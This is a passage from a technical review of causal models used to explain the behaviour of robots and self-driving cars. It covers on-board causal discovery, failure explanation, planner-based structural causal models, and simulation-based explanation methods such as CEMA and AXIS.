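*ROS-Causal* (Castri, Beraldo and colleagues, 2024) analyses data on the robot itself, whereas robotics researchers have usually collected data first and analysed them later on another computer. It runs inside the Robot Operating System (ROS), the standard software framework in robotics. The software records the movements of the robot and a nearby person and converts them into quantities such as the risk of a collision. It runs the causal discovery algorithm PCMCI, or a faster variant, on each batch of data while the next one accumulates, then deletes the batch to save memory. It outputs a causal graph that the robot's other software can read, with a strength and a confidence level for each arrow.

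The same group tested the software with real people in *Experimental Evaluation of ROS-Causal in Real-World Human-Robot Spatial Interaction Scenarios* (Castri, Beraldo and colleagues, 2024). Fifteen participants took turns walking between four goals in a laboratory while TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, kept crossing their path. The software used the person's speed, their distance from the goal and their risk of colliding with the robot as variables. The researchers expected speed to affect distance and risk, and each of these to affect speed. The graph they show, from one participant, had arrows for these four effects and matched a graph from their simulator.

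The researchers describe this as the first causal model of human and robot movement that a robot built on board at runtime. The robot learned the graph's arrows from data gathered on the spot, which goes further than re-estimating probabilities in a fixed graph. But the test was easy, because only six arrows are possible between three variables and the researchers expected four of them. The graph also describes why the person slows down, not why the robot acts, and the software had no component for reasoning with it.

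The group's 2026 framework is more useful but learns less from operating data. Castri and colleagues keep a graph learned in simulation and re-estimate only its probabilities in the real building. The simulated robot gathered an hour of data in each of two conference scenarios, and a method related to PCMCI learned the graph from both together. The group estimates that learning this six-variable graph from real data would take about two hours of recording and six minutes of computation, compared with two minutes of recording per scenario for the update.

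The robot uses this model to plan its route, scoring each stretch by its length, the crowd density expected there at that time and the expected battery use. To predict battery use, the model has to distinguish setting a speed from observing one, because unexpected obstacles both slow the robot down and drain its battery. Across simulations with different numbers of obstacles, the do-calculation predicted battery use more accurately than ordinary conditional probabilities.

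They also tested the robot with 20 volunteers, who formed queues in a corridor and gathered around mock food stations. A standard planner took the shortest route into the crowd and reached only 3 of 9 waypoints in the corridor and 2 of 6 at the food stations. The causal planner reached every waypoint by taking detours roughly 60 to 70 per cent longer. The trials were short, and Castri and colleagues leave extensive repetition to future work.

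The framework does not generate explanations, but its model would suit that purpose better than the ROS-Causal graph. The robot could explain a detour by citing the queue that usually forms in the corridor during poster sessions. Because the robot scores routes partly by expected crowd density, this explanation would cite a factor that did influence its choice.

### Explaining why a cube fell

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) use a learned model to produce explanations directly. Their robot stacks one small cube on another and explains what went wrong if the upper cube falls off.

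The researchers first choose the variables, which are the two horizontal offsets between the cubes (left to right and front to back), the height of the drop, the colour of each cube, and whether the upper cube stays on. A simulator then drops the cube 20,000 times with random offsets, heights and colours. Like the coin toss in the corridor, the random choice prevents any hidden factor from influencing both the drop and its result. An algorithm learns a causal Bayesian network from these data. It draws arrows to success from the offsets and the height but not from the colours. It also fills in a table of success probabilities, with each offset divided into five intervals and the height into seven.

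After a failure, the robot finds the table entry for the failed attempt. From there it tries changing one variable by one interval, then making two such changes, and so on until it reaches a setting with a predicted success rate above 80 per cent. It gives the difference between that setting and the actual one as the explanation. In one example, the robot released the cube from 5 cm up and 1.5 cm off-centre, with a predicted success rate of 58 per cent. Lowering the release height by one interval raises the predicted rate to 91 per cent, so the explanation is that the robot released the cube from too high.

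This method gives a contrastive explanation and needs very little human labelling, only a record of whether each attempt succeeded. Earlier methods required people to label the cause of each failure or rank which relations mattered.

However, the example has two equally good answers. Moving the cube one interval towards the centre would also have been enough, and the robot reports the height only because its search tries the variables in a particular order. If the arm had slipped sideways on that attempt, an engineer would have needed the other answer.

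The explanation is also less specific to the case than it sounds. Marfil and colleagues place the method at Pearl's level of intervention, not counterfactuals. The 91 per cent is the general success rate for drops of that kind, calculated without using evidence from this particular failed attempt.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the model, without retraining it, in 180 drops by each of two real robots. They report 70 per cent accuracy, and 72 per cent for a second task in which a robot dropped balls into containers. These figures measure how closely the predicted success rates matched the real ones, not whether the explanations were correct. The largest errors came from higher drops, which failed more often in reality than in the simulation. A robot relying on the model might therefore attribute a failure caused by the height to a small offset.

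A follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), extends the method from explaining failures to predicting and preventing them. Other researchers have studied whether explanations of failures help users, which is a separate question from whether the causal model is correct.

### Explaining why a plan was rejected

Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz (2026), in *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery*, diagnose problems before the robot moves. In their simulation, a robot carries a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a table. A planner proposes where the robot should stand at the counter and at the table and which arm it should use, and a separate program tests the plan. If the plan fails the test, a standard planner draws another at random.

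All the learning happens before operation. The researchers fit a probability model to 1,742 successful runs and decide which variables count as causes. They then arrange the model as a causal circuit, a structure that can calculate the effects of interventions exactly and quickly. At runtime, the robot only queries the circuit. When the tester rejects a plan, the circuit identifies the variable whose value is least plausible given the successful runs and provides a better range for it. The planner keeps to that range in its next attempt and redraws the other values.

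With a well-fitted model, this reduced failed attempts over 5,000 runs from 97 to 87 (10.3 per cent). With a deliberately degraded model, failed attempts fell from 4,280 to 2,674 (37 per cent), and the average recovery took 1.13 attempts instead of 2.86.

These results show that the recommendations help, but they are weaker evidence that the circuit identifies the right cause, because an unusual value is not always harmful. The robot might stand in a rare but good spot at the counter while a common position at the table causes the collision. The circuit would then identify the counter position as the cause, and the next plan might still succeed because the planner redraws the table position too. To test the diagnosis, the researchers would have to correct only the identified variable and leave everything else unchanged.

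### Correcting clumsy driving

The patrolling robot of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, changes its motion when a fixed causal Bayesian network predicts that its driving would look incompetent. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) introduced the network in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*. They drew the graph by hand and learned only the probabilities, using 2,964 ratings by 60 people who followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The network's inputs describe eight seconds of driving, including how much the robot turned and whether it got closer to its goal.

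Liang and colleagues tested the network's estimates on a real TIAGo robot by comparing them with their own labels of 57 eight-second recordings as competent or not. They measured the agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 when they counted a predicted probability above 0.6 as competent, but only 0.23 with a cut-off of 0.9. The higher figure is encouraging, but it measures agreement with the researchers rather than with passers-by, and at a favourable cut-off.

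While driving, the robot predicts its path over the next eight seconds. If the estimated competence is below 0.5, it searches for the smallest change in motion that would raise the estimate enough, much as the cube-stacking robot searches for a better drop. It drives with that change for one second, then checks again.

In ten runs around a corner, these corrections reduced the share of time the robot stood still from 47 to 11 per cent, although its path became less direct. On straight routes, where the standard software already drove almost perfectly, they made the robot's performance slightly worse. They also sometimes sent it towards a wall, because the network has no variable for walls.

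### Diagnosing faulty perception

A robot may also act wrongly because it misperceives the scene, as when a detector mistakes a shadow for a car. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find the source of such errors and tested it on a simulated spacecraft that navigates by camera near an asteroid.

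Han and colleagues specify the causal graph by hand. In the graph, the type of fault and the spacecraft's motion affect the results of six tests, such as how many landmarks are visible and how sharp the image is. They use data only to estimate the range of test results to expect under each fault. The data come from 30 simulated scenarios for each of three faults: a rapidly moving scene, a damaged lens and a view with too little visible detail. For a real spacecraft, engineers would gather the data in controlled experiments before the mission.

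At runtime, the system calculates which test results each fault would produce in the current situation, compares them with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault. It can also rotate the spacecraft to a view that would make the faults easier to tell apart, which is a good use of a robot's ability to intervene. Every method tested, including fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the version that chose its own rotations succeeded with mild ones.

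The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that it is on the list. If something else went wrong, the system could still detect a problem but would attribute it to the listed fault with the most similar results.

### Hidden common causes

The algorithm got the corridor example right only because the robot recorded whether the corridor was crowded. Without that column in the log, slow driving and near misses would still be correlated, and the algorithm would wrongly draw an arrow from one to the other. A longer log would only strengthen the apparent evidence for that arrow.

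Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues left walls and pedestrians out of their graph because they had too little data for a larger one, and they acknowledge that this breaks the assumption of no hidden common causes. They saw little harm in practice, though the model recommended driving towards a wall in 1 of their 20 test scenarios. It later made a similar recommendation on Liang and colleagues' robot.

Some discovery algorithms do not assume that every common cause has been measured. One of them, Fast Causal Inference, marks the links that a hidden cause might explain instead of presenting them as direct influences, so a robot can at least avoid giving these doubtful links as explanations. *TCD-Arena* (2026) provides a way to test how well discovery methods for time series perform when their assumptions fail.

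Random interventions are a more powerful answer, but a hospital will not want a robot to choose its speed at random near patients. Researchers therefore run most of these experiments in simulation, where the only hidden causes are the ones that programmers put there. The simulator used for the 2026 framework makes battery use depend on speed and obstacles, and crowds depend on time and place, so the algorithm that found those links was largely recovering what the programmers had written. Models learned this way share the main weakness of design-based models, because a simulator also leaves out whatever its designers did not foresee.

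The best reply is to check whether graphs learned separately in simulation and reality agree. ROS-Causal passed this test with three variables and one person avoiding one robot. The result is promising, but that setting is much simpler than a busy hospital.

### Hand-chosen variables

In all these systems, people chose the variables. A discovery algorithm can remove a variable from the list, as it did with the colours of the cubes, but it cannot add one. If a draught sometimes knocked the upper cube off, the robot would still explain the failure by height or position.

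People often supply some of the arrows too. In the ball-dropping task, the algorithm found four links among the container's type, size, height and curvature but could not determine their directions, so Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro set the directions by hand.

Supporters can reply that listing variables is much easier than specifying rules. The designers of the cube-stacking robot had to suspect that drop height might matter, but they did not need to know how much or in combination with what. Including some variables that turn out to be irrelevant also does little harm. Learning is therefore an improvement on hand-written trees of causes, even though designers must still anticipate which variables might matter.

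In *A Human-Centered Approach for Bootstrapping Causal Graph Creation*, Tram, Gutierrez and Beksi (2024) accept that people will be involved and try to make the work easier for them. Their augmented-reality system lets a person choose variables, propose links, carry out interventions and check the graph at every step. They have early results from a robot arm that picks up and places objects. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues suggest that large language models could propose candidate graphs when data are scarce.

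### Rare failures

A robot that works well produces few examples of the failures it may have to explain, and even a simple task can require a lot of data. The cube-stacking model divides each offset into five intervals and the height into seven, which makes 175 combinations. The 20,000 simulated drops provide about 114 examples of each combination, but the 180 drops by each real robot would have provided about one. Data about people are even harder to collect. The 2,964 ratings from the virtual warehouse took months to gather and were still too few to learn a graph from.

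Simulation can produce any number of failures, but only if it reproduces their causes, and the cube simulator already overestimated the success of high drops. Vasantakumaar and colleagues avoid the need for failure data by learning only from successes, but this means their method treats anything unusual as suspect.

Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues handle scarce data by having their search recommend only combinations that occur more than five times in the data. This prevents the robot from copying a manoeuvre that worked once by luck, but it does not help when the robot's own situation is rare. Liang and colleagues had to disregard the network's estimate whenever it gave a zero chance of competence, because its data did not cover that kind of motion. Vasantakumaar and colleagues' system withholds its recommendation if every value in a plan lies outside the training data. Withholding it is safer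 than guessing, but leaves the operator without a diagnosis for the most unfamiliar failures.

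## The view that the model should describe how the system decides

When a passenger asks why the car overtook a truck, they are asking about a calculation in which the car compared several manoeuvres and overtaking came out best. Some researchers therefore want the causal model to represent that comparison. The model's variables would be the quantities the planner used, such as predicted risks and costs, and an intervention would mean changing one of them and running the planner again.

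Because the planner is software, engineers can read its equations instead of inferring them from driving data. A model of the planner also shows why the car preferred one permitted manoeuvre to another, which the traffic charts of Grundt and colleagues could not show.

### Markov decision processes

Many planners that deal with uncertainty use a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the situations the system can be in, and its actions are the things the system can do. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a, s′) measures how good that step is, with costs as negative rewards. In an MDP, the system knows its current state exactly, but not which state an action will lead to.

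A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To find the best one, the planner works out the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. In words, a state is worth what its best action should earn immediately, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The reason for an action may therefore lie several steps ahead. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that explaining a series of decisions raises problems that explaining a single decision does not.

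### Overtaking a truck

Suppose our car is behind a slow truck. Staying there costs 10. Overtaking costs 6 if it goes well and 40 if it goes wrong, and the car estimates the risk of its going wrong at 10 per cent. The expected cost of overtaking is

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 40 = 9.4

The expected cost of overtaking is less than 10, so the car overtakes. If the risk were p, the expected cost would be 6 + 34p, which reaches 10 when p is about 11.8 per cent. At any higher risk, the car would have stayed behind the truck. The low risk estimate is therefore a cause of the decision, because changing it alone can change what the car does.

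The car overtook because it estimated the risk at 10 per cent, and that estimate would still be the cause if the true risk was 20 per cent. A collision investigator would want to know about the estimate, but could not learn it from a causal model that described only the traffic.

### Turning the planner into a causal model

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert any MDP into SCMs, exactly in some cases and approximately in others. It uses two models because a single combined one would be slower and couldn't be used to answer any more questions.

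One model covers the system's situation and treats the policy as fixed. Features such as "the left lane is free" determine the state, and the state determines the action. Intervening means changing a feature and looking up what the policy would do instead.

The other model represents how the planner solves the MDP. Every reward, transition probability and state value is a variable, and the structural equation for each state value is the formula for V(s) above. The last layer compares the actions and picks the best. The paper's equation for this last step omits the immediate reward, which a working version has to include. Changing a probability affects the state values and, through them, the choice of action, as it would if the planner had solved a slightly different problem.

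The arrows in this second graph run from later states to earlier ones, because the car predicts what will follow a manoeuvre before choosing it. If the car can return to a state it has already been in, the arrows form a loop, which the method cannot handle. To avoid this, the researchers look only a limited number of steps ahead and delete the arrows that point the wrong way. They prove that the graph preserves the planner's causes and effects if the planner itself looks a limited number of steps ahead; otherwise, the graph is an approximation.

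The two models give four kinds of explanation. The truck example shows all four if we suppose that 5 of the 6 units for a successful overtaking are the predicted cost of the journey after passing the truck.

| Kind | Why the car overtook | What would have kept it behind the truck |
|---|---|---|
| State | The left lane was free | A vehicle in the left lane |
| Reward | Staying behind the truck was costly | A cost of staying below 9.4 |
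| Transition | Overtaking was unlikely to go wrong | A risk above 11.8 per cent |
| Value | The journey would go well once past the truck | A predicted cost after the truck above about 5.7 |

All four explanations are true, so choosing which one to give the passenger requires another criterion. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, divides the task into working out what the user is asking, finding the causes, selecting some of them and putting them into words. The method mainly helps with finding causes. It also helps somewhat with selection by giving each cause a responsibility score between 0 and 1. The score is higher if many alternative values of the variable would change the action, and lower if other variables would have to change as well.

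### A robot that preferred repairs

Nashed and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot crossing a grid towards one of four goals. The robot had data on its position, the time left before it broke down, and whether its location was normal, dangerous or suitable for repairs.

In one scenario, the robot moved left instead of heading straight for a goal worth 90. The cause with the highest score, 0.85, was the time left before a breakdown, because the robot would have broken down before reaching that goal.

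In another scenario, the robot came to a fork where chance partly decided which path it would end up on. Moving left gave it a 60 per cent chance of heading for a goal worth −50 and a 40 per cent chance of heading for one worth 80. It moved left, and the causes of that choice were the odds on both sides of the fork. When the two left-hand goals were made equally valuable, only the odds on the right remained a cause, because it no longer mattered which of them the robot reached.

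The most useful result shows how an explanation can help an engineer find a badly chosen reward. When a repair lowered the robot's reward by 1 unit, the values of two of the goals were causes of its move to the left. One of them stopped being a cause when a repair instead raised the reward by 2 units, because the robot now planned to visit a repair spot and be serviced again and again. An engineer who asked why that goal had disappeared from the explanation would find the faulty reward.

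Nashed and colleagues also ran a study in which people preferred these explanations to those from older methods. The study used scenes from a simulated motorway, which partly answers the criticism that the method has been applied only to simple grids.

### Action-influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier method, which built causal models for systems that had no such planner. These systems were agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They were "model-free", meaning that they learned which actions bring rewards without learning to predict what those actions do, so they had no transition probabilities to convert.

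The researchers instead built an action-influence model, an SCM in which each arrow belongs to an action. In their model of the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, the number of supply depots has an equation that applies only when the agent builds a depot. People draw the graph by hand, and a regression method fits the equations to the agent's recorded experience during training.

To answer a "why?" question, the system follows the arrows from the action to the variables that represent rewards, then reports the beginning and end of the chain. To answer a "why not?" question, it traces the chains for both actions and reports where they differ. In one example, a user asks why the agent did not build barracks. The system replies that it was better to build a supply depot to have more depots, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

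Madumal and colleagues tested the models by using them to predict the agent's next action. With the best of three regression methods, the predictions were correct 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II and 86 per cent in a pole-balancing task. Accuracy in three other tasks was between 70 and 74 per cent. The models could not properly represent a walking robot's continuous range of movements, and their accuracy in that task was only 57 per cent.

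A model can predict well even if its explanations do not give the agent's own reasons. An action-influence model describes how actions affect the game, but the StarCraft agent chose its actions without predicting those effects. Building more depots may well have helped it to win, and training may have favoured building them for that reason. But the agent did not make the comparison between depots and barracks that the explanation suggests.

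Madumal and colleagues call the hand-drawn graph a weakness. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later work extends these models to continuous actions and no longer requires the causal structure to be known in advance.

### Vehicles that enter and leave the scene

On a real road, other drivers make their own plans. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) gives every vehicle in the model its own planner. The planner simulates several combinations of speed, lane and timing and picks the one with the highest reward. A controller turns the choice into steering and motor torque, and further equations calculate how the vehicle moves. Separate modules, called links, calculate the distance between each pair of vehicles and whether they collide.

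Howard and Kunze take these equations from physics and control engineering. They argue against learning them from data, partly because they had found in earlier tests that driving data can be unsuitable for causal discovery.

Ordinary SCMs handle time by making a new copy of every variable for each moment. At 25 readings a second, ten seconds of driving would need 250 copies of each vehicle's speed. Howard and Kunze keep one copy and let its equation refer back to its own previous value:

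speed now = speed one step ago + acceleration × length of the step

The model stores past values separately, so the graph stays the same size however long the drive lasts.

To handle traffic that comes and goes, Howard and Kunze add inputs called socket variables. A socket takes its value from a probability distribution until someone connects another module to it, and it can return to the distribution when that module is removed. Other variables switch at set times, so the model can record when each vehicle was present. Howard and Kunze prove that the latest version of the model can still describe earlier moments correctly, which is essential for investigating a crash. Adding a vehicle changes the model's structure at runtime, but the change is easy because the designers have already written the module.

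The demonstration used a crash adapted from highD, a dataset of drone footage of German motorways. *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (Howard, 2025) explains that the footage seems to contain no collisions, so one had to be created by making a car change lanes in front of another that had just braked. The model then replayed the scene with each action removed. Without the lane change, there was no crash. Without the braking, there was a crash whether or not the first car changed lanes. Howard concludes that the driver who changed lanes was to blame, not the driver who braked.

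That conclusion depends on how the question describes the outcome. Howard and Kunze say that if the second car had not braked, it would have hit a different vehicle. The braking therefore affected whether this crash happened, but not whether any crash happened. An insurer asking about the damage to these two cars could get a different answer from a road-safety researcher asking why there was a crash at all.

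### Learning what other drivers value

Engineers know the rewards in their own car's planner, but they have to guess what other drivers want. Howard shows how much these guesses can matter with a scene in which two pedestrians each wait for the other to go first. The model gives a weight of 0.8 to finishing a task and 0.2 to personal space, and Howard notes that these weights strongly influence the results.

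Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward*, estimate such weights from a single manoeuvre. They simulate other manoeuvres the driver could have chosen and score each one by how closely its outcome resembles what the driver did. They then use linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce these scores. The weights form the driver's reward profile and apply to five measures, which cover lane changes, the distance to the vehicle in front, driving fast, driving slowly and avoiding collisions.

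The method then tests whether another car influenced the driver. It uses the profile to plan the driver's manoeuvre twice, once in the scene as it happened and once in a simulated scene where the other car carried on as before. If the two plans differ by more than a set amount, the other car's action counts as a cause. The profile supplies a motive for the explanation, for example that the driver slowed down because another car overtook and the driver wanted to be safe.

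In one real scene, a driver joined a motorway just after a car already in the lane had sped up. The method found that if the car had not sped up, the driver would have had to slow down or risk a collision. According to the profile, the driver wanted to change lanes and avoid a crash, which is a sensible account of merging.

Howard and colleagues ran a larger test on 115 scenes from highD. In each scene, two cars were close together in the same lane, and the researchers assumed that these two influenced each other and that the other vehicles were independent. The method produced far fewer false links than their earlier reward-based method, but another of their earlier methods had a higher F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported links that are real) with recall (the share of real links that are reported).

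The paper reports a best F1 score of 0.768 and a recall of 0.835, which imply a precision of about 0.71. This fits poorly with its description of the method as precise but prone to missing links. The two figures may have been swapped, in which case precision was about 0.91.

The test checks only which vehicles influenced each other, not whether the drivers had the motives in their profiles. In one scene where a lane divided, the method correctly found that two vehicles had interacted, so a score based only on interactions would count the scene as a success. But the car veered off the road in both of the plans the method compared, and none of the five measures rewarded staying in lane.

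Howard and colleagues also acknowledge that if a driver's real motive is not among the five measures, the regression may substitute one of the five for it. A driver who slows down to look for an exit could appear to prefer a long distance from the car ahead.

### Models that grow with the planner

The main practical objection is the model's size. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) points out that an action-influence model has an equation for every pairing of an action with a variable. The StarCraft agent, with four actions and nine variables, needs 36 equations, but a system with 50 actions and 100 variables would need 5,000.

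Models of the full planning calculation grow much faster. The grid robot's four features can combine in 972 ways. With four actions, that allows up to 7.6 million rewards and transition probabilities, although most of the transitions are impossible. The exact method also has to test combinations of variables, so its running time can grow exponentially.

Nashed and colleagues reduce the work in several ways. The model can leave out states the robot cannot reach within a few steps. It can also replace many separate probabilities with the rule that generated them. For example, if a robot's wheels are equally likely to slip everywhere, one variable for slipping can replace thousands of table entries.

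The researchers can also test a random sample of alternatives instead of all of them. Sampling can miss a cause, but every cause it finds meets their definition. The chance of missing a cause with responsibility score ρ is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ after n samples, so 50 samples would miss a cause with a score of 0.1 at most about 0.5 per cent of the time. In experiments with a simulated lunar lander, sampling stayed fast as the number of features increased to eight, while the exact method became impractical.

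This reply is convincing for planners that work with a short list of features. But a car in city traffic may have to track dozens of road users, each with a position, speed and likely destination, and the lander experiments provide little evidence about problems of that size. Gyevnar and colleagues compare simulated futures instead of building a fixed graph.

### Systems with no explicit planner

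Some self-driving cars use a single neural network, trained end to end, to turn camera images into steering and braking. Such a network may contain no rewards or transition probabilities that anyone can read. It may not compute a risk estimate either, in which case there is no estimate to change from 10 to 12 per cent.

Nashed and colleagues reply that their method can still test the network from outside, by changing a feature of the situation, running the network again and checking whether the action changes. They have done this with policies learned by neural networks, including one for simulated motorway driving. Such a test could show that our car would have stayed behind the truck if the left lane had been occupied.

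They accept that only explanations by state remain possible after this change. Explanations by reward or transition need a model of the world, which the network does not expose in a form people can interpret. Even explanations by state become harder if the network takes in raw images, because "the left lane is free" is then no longer an input that anyone can switch off. Someone would have to produce a realistic image of the same road with a car in that lane and nothing else changed.

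Another option is to estimate a reward profile from the network's behaviour, as Howard and colleagues do for human drivers, whose planning is also hidden. This might predict the car's next manoeuvre quite well. But the profile's weights would describe a planner that behaves like the network, and the network itself might work differently.

Many of these difficulties disappear if engineers keep a separate planner and use neural networks only to supply its inputs. Explaining why a network supplied a particular input would still require another method, as it does for the crossing controller's vehicle detector.

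## The view that simulated alternatives can replace a causal graph

A self-driving car's planner has to predict how the surrounding traffic may move, and Gyevnar and colleagues use the same predictions to explain what the car did. When a passenger asks about an action, their system goes back to a moment before it, simulates many ways the scene could have continued, and compares the simulations in which the car took that action with those in which it did not. The system needs only a forward model, which is a simulator that predicts how a situation may continue from a given moment, and it has no causal graph.

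They avoid an SCM for several reasons. Traffic contains so many influences that a passenger could not understand a model covering them all. The model could also become too large to compute with. Among 5 vehicles there are 20 ways for one to influence another, and among 20 vehicles there are 380, even before the model includes speeds, positions and times. Because vehicles keep arriving and leaving, the system might also have to recompute the model frequently. Howard and Kunze's later socket variables reduce only this last problem.

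A forward model can be a planner, a trained neural network or a model learned from recorded traffic. Engineers can therefore use the method on a car driven by a neural network, as long as they can run the network in simulation. The simulations would show, for example, that changing lanes shortens the trip, but as with the StarCraft agent, that may not be why the network changes lanes.

### Rewinding and replaying

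Gyevnar and colleagues tested the method, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), on a planner called IGP2. The planner predicts where each nearby vehicle is heading and searches for its own best route through simulated traffic. It builds routes out of named manoeuvres such as "change left" and "give way", and the explanations use the same names.

CEMA starts from a hand-coded question that specifies the action and whether it is in the past, present or future. It then rewinds the scene to a point before the action. To find the mechanistic causes of the lane change, it goes back to the start of the car's previous action, so that the events in between can also turn out differently. To find the purpose, it goes back only to the moment before the lane change, because the car's rewards depend on what it does from then on.

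From that point, CEMA runs the forward model K times, with K = 100 in the main tests. In each run, it samples a destination and a path for every other vehicle from IGP2's predictions, and IGP2 drives the car. CEMA slightly raises the probability of unlikely behaviour so that it sometimes occurs. It marks each run 1 if the car takes the action again and 0 otherwise. It also records the car's rewards, which include trip time, collisions and how sharply the car accelerates.

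For a mechanistic explanation, CEMA describes the vehicles in each run with yes-or-no features, such as whether a vehicle slows down, stops or is slower than our car. It computes these features separately for the periods before and after the action starts, since a feature that encourages a lane change early and discourages it later would otherwise seem to have no effect. It then fits a logistic regression, which weights each feature based on how well it helps predict whether the action recurs. CEMA proposes the features with the largest weights as the causes.

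For a teleological explanation, CEMA takes each reward's average in the runs with the action and subtracts its average in the runs without it. The reward with the largest difference is taken as the action's purpose.

### One hundred simulated lane changes

Suppose CEMA simulates our lane change 100 times, and the car ahead slows in 60 of the simulations.

| | Our car changes lanes | Our car stays in its lane |
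|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows | 54 | 6 |
| Car ahead keeps its speed | 4 | 36 |

When the car ahead slows, the odds of a lane change are 54 to 6, or 9. When it keeps its speed, they are 4 to 36, or 1/9. The first figure is 81 times the second, and with only one feature in the regression, its weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

ln 81 ≈ 4.4

A feature that didn't affect the decision, such as a lorry braking on the opposite carriageway, would have about the same odds in both rows and a weight near zero. CEMA would therefore answer that our car changed lanes because the car ahead slowed.

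The simulations contain exceptions that the equation C = L and G doesn't allow. In 6 simulations our car stayed behind a slowing vehicle, perhaps because there was no gap, and in 4 it changed lanes for some other reason. CEMA doesn't need to explain these cases to rank the causes.

To find the purpose, CEMA runs another 100 simulations, this time from just before the lane change. If the trip averages 31 seconds with the lane change and 38 without it, the difference is 7 seconds, and CEMA explains that our car changed lanes to arrive sooner. Ranking this difference against those for the other rewards requires a common scale, because the 7 becomes 0.12 if the system measures trips in minutes. The planner's weights for the rewards could provide that scale.

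CEMA can also answer "what if?" questions. In one test, a car turned onto a main road without giving way because vehicle 3 had stopped to let it in. When the passenger asked what would have happened if vehicle 3 had gone straight, CEMA generated the answer "We would slow down and give way." It found this answer by sampling alternative continuations and picking one in which vehicle 3 goes straight.

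### How people select causes

CEMA's ranking is based on a theory from psychology. A forest fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people say lightning caused it. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, explain this with the counterfactual effect size model. According to the model, people imagine various ways an event could have gone and choose the cause that makes the most difference across them.

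People tend to imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what happened. The model expresses this with a number s between 0 and 1, called the stability parameter. For each variable that comes from outside the causal model, people keep its actual value with probability s, and otherwise draw a new value according to how common it is. The probability of imagining that X has the value x is therefore

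s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × P(x)

where P(x) is the ordinary probability of x, and δ(x) is 1 if x is what actually happened and 0 if it is not.

In the lane-change example, the car ahead slows 10% of the time and there is a gap 50% of the time. This time both happened. If s is 0.5, a person imagines the car ahead slowing with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a gap with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Under the rule C = L and G, the correlation with the lane change across these imagined cases is 0.76 for the slowing and 0.48 for the gap. The model therefore predicts that people will say our car changed lanes because the car ahead slowed, even though the gap was just as necessary. If gaps were rare and slowing was common, it would predict that people would cite the gap instead.

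Quillien and Lucas tested the theory with a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. Each urn holds 20 balls, of which 1 is coloured in the first urn, 10 in the second and 19 in the third. When a player drew three coloured balls, participants gave the second urn the most credit for the win, rating it 6.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.5 for the first and 5.1 for the third. This fits the model, because in many imagined replays the player draws a coloured ball from the third urn but not from the first, so the result depends on the draw from the second.

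In another version, the player drew a black ball from the third urn and won with the other two. Participants now rated the first urn higher than the second (7.7 to 6.4). The urns had not changed, so people must have considered what happened in that particular game. Across the experiments, the best value of s was 0.73.

The theory has competitors. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested the leading models on a situation with both direct and more distant causes. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading models, but every model had some failures.

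CEMA also departs from the theory it uses. It keeps everything that happened before the rewind point and redraws everything afterwards, so s is effectively 1 before that point and 0 after it. People in the urn game kept much more of the actual outcome. Regression weights can also rank causes differently from correlations. Suppose a feature occurs in only 10 of the 100 simulations, and our car changes lanes in all 10. The feature's correlation with the lane change is only 0.28, but its regression weight is infinite unless the software penalises large weights, as common packages do by default.

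### Letting a language model question the simulator

CEMA uses the same procedure for every question. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), in which a language model instead decides what to simulate. AXIS needs only a simulator in which it can override a vehicle's normal behaviour, not a forward model that supplies probabilities, which can be hard to obtain. The language model can use four queries.

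| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Add | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| Remove | Runs the scene without a particular vehicle |
| What if | Makes a vehicle perform a given manoeuvre at a given time |
| What | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The language model first receives the user's question and a written description of the scene, which can include the road layout and each vehicle's positions, speeds and manoeuvres. In each round, the model sends one query, and the simulator goes to the relevant moment, makes the requested change and lets the other vehicles respond. AXIS converts the result, including the car's rewards, into text, and the language model writes a provisional explanation. The rounds end when the model replies "DONE" or after ten rounds, and the model then writes a final explanation using the information from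 every round. Most of the models tested stopped after about five rounds.

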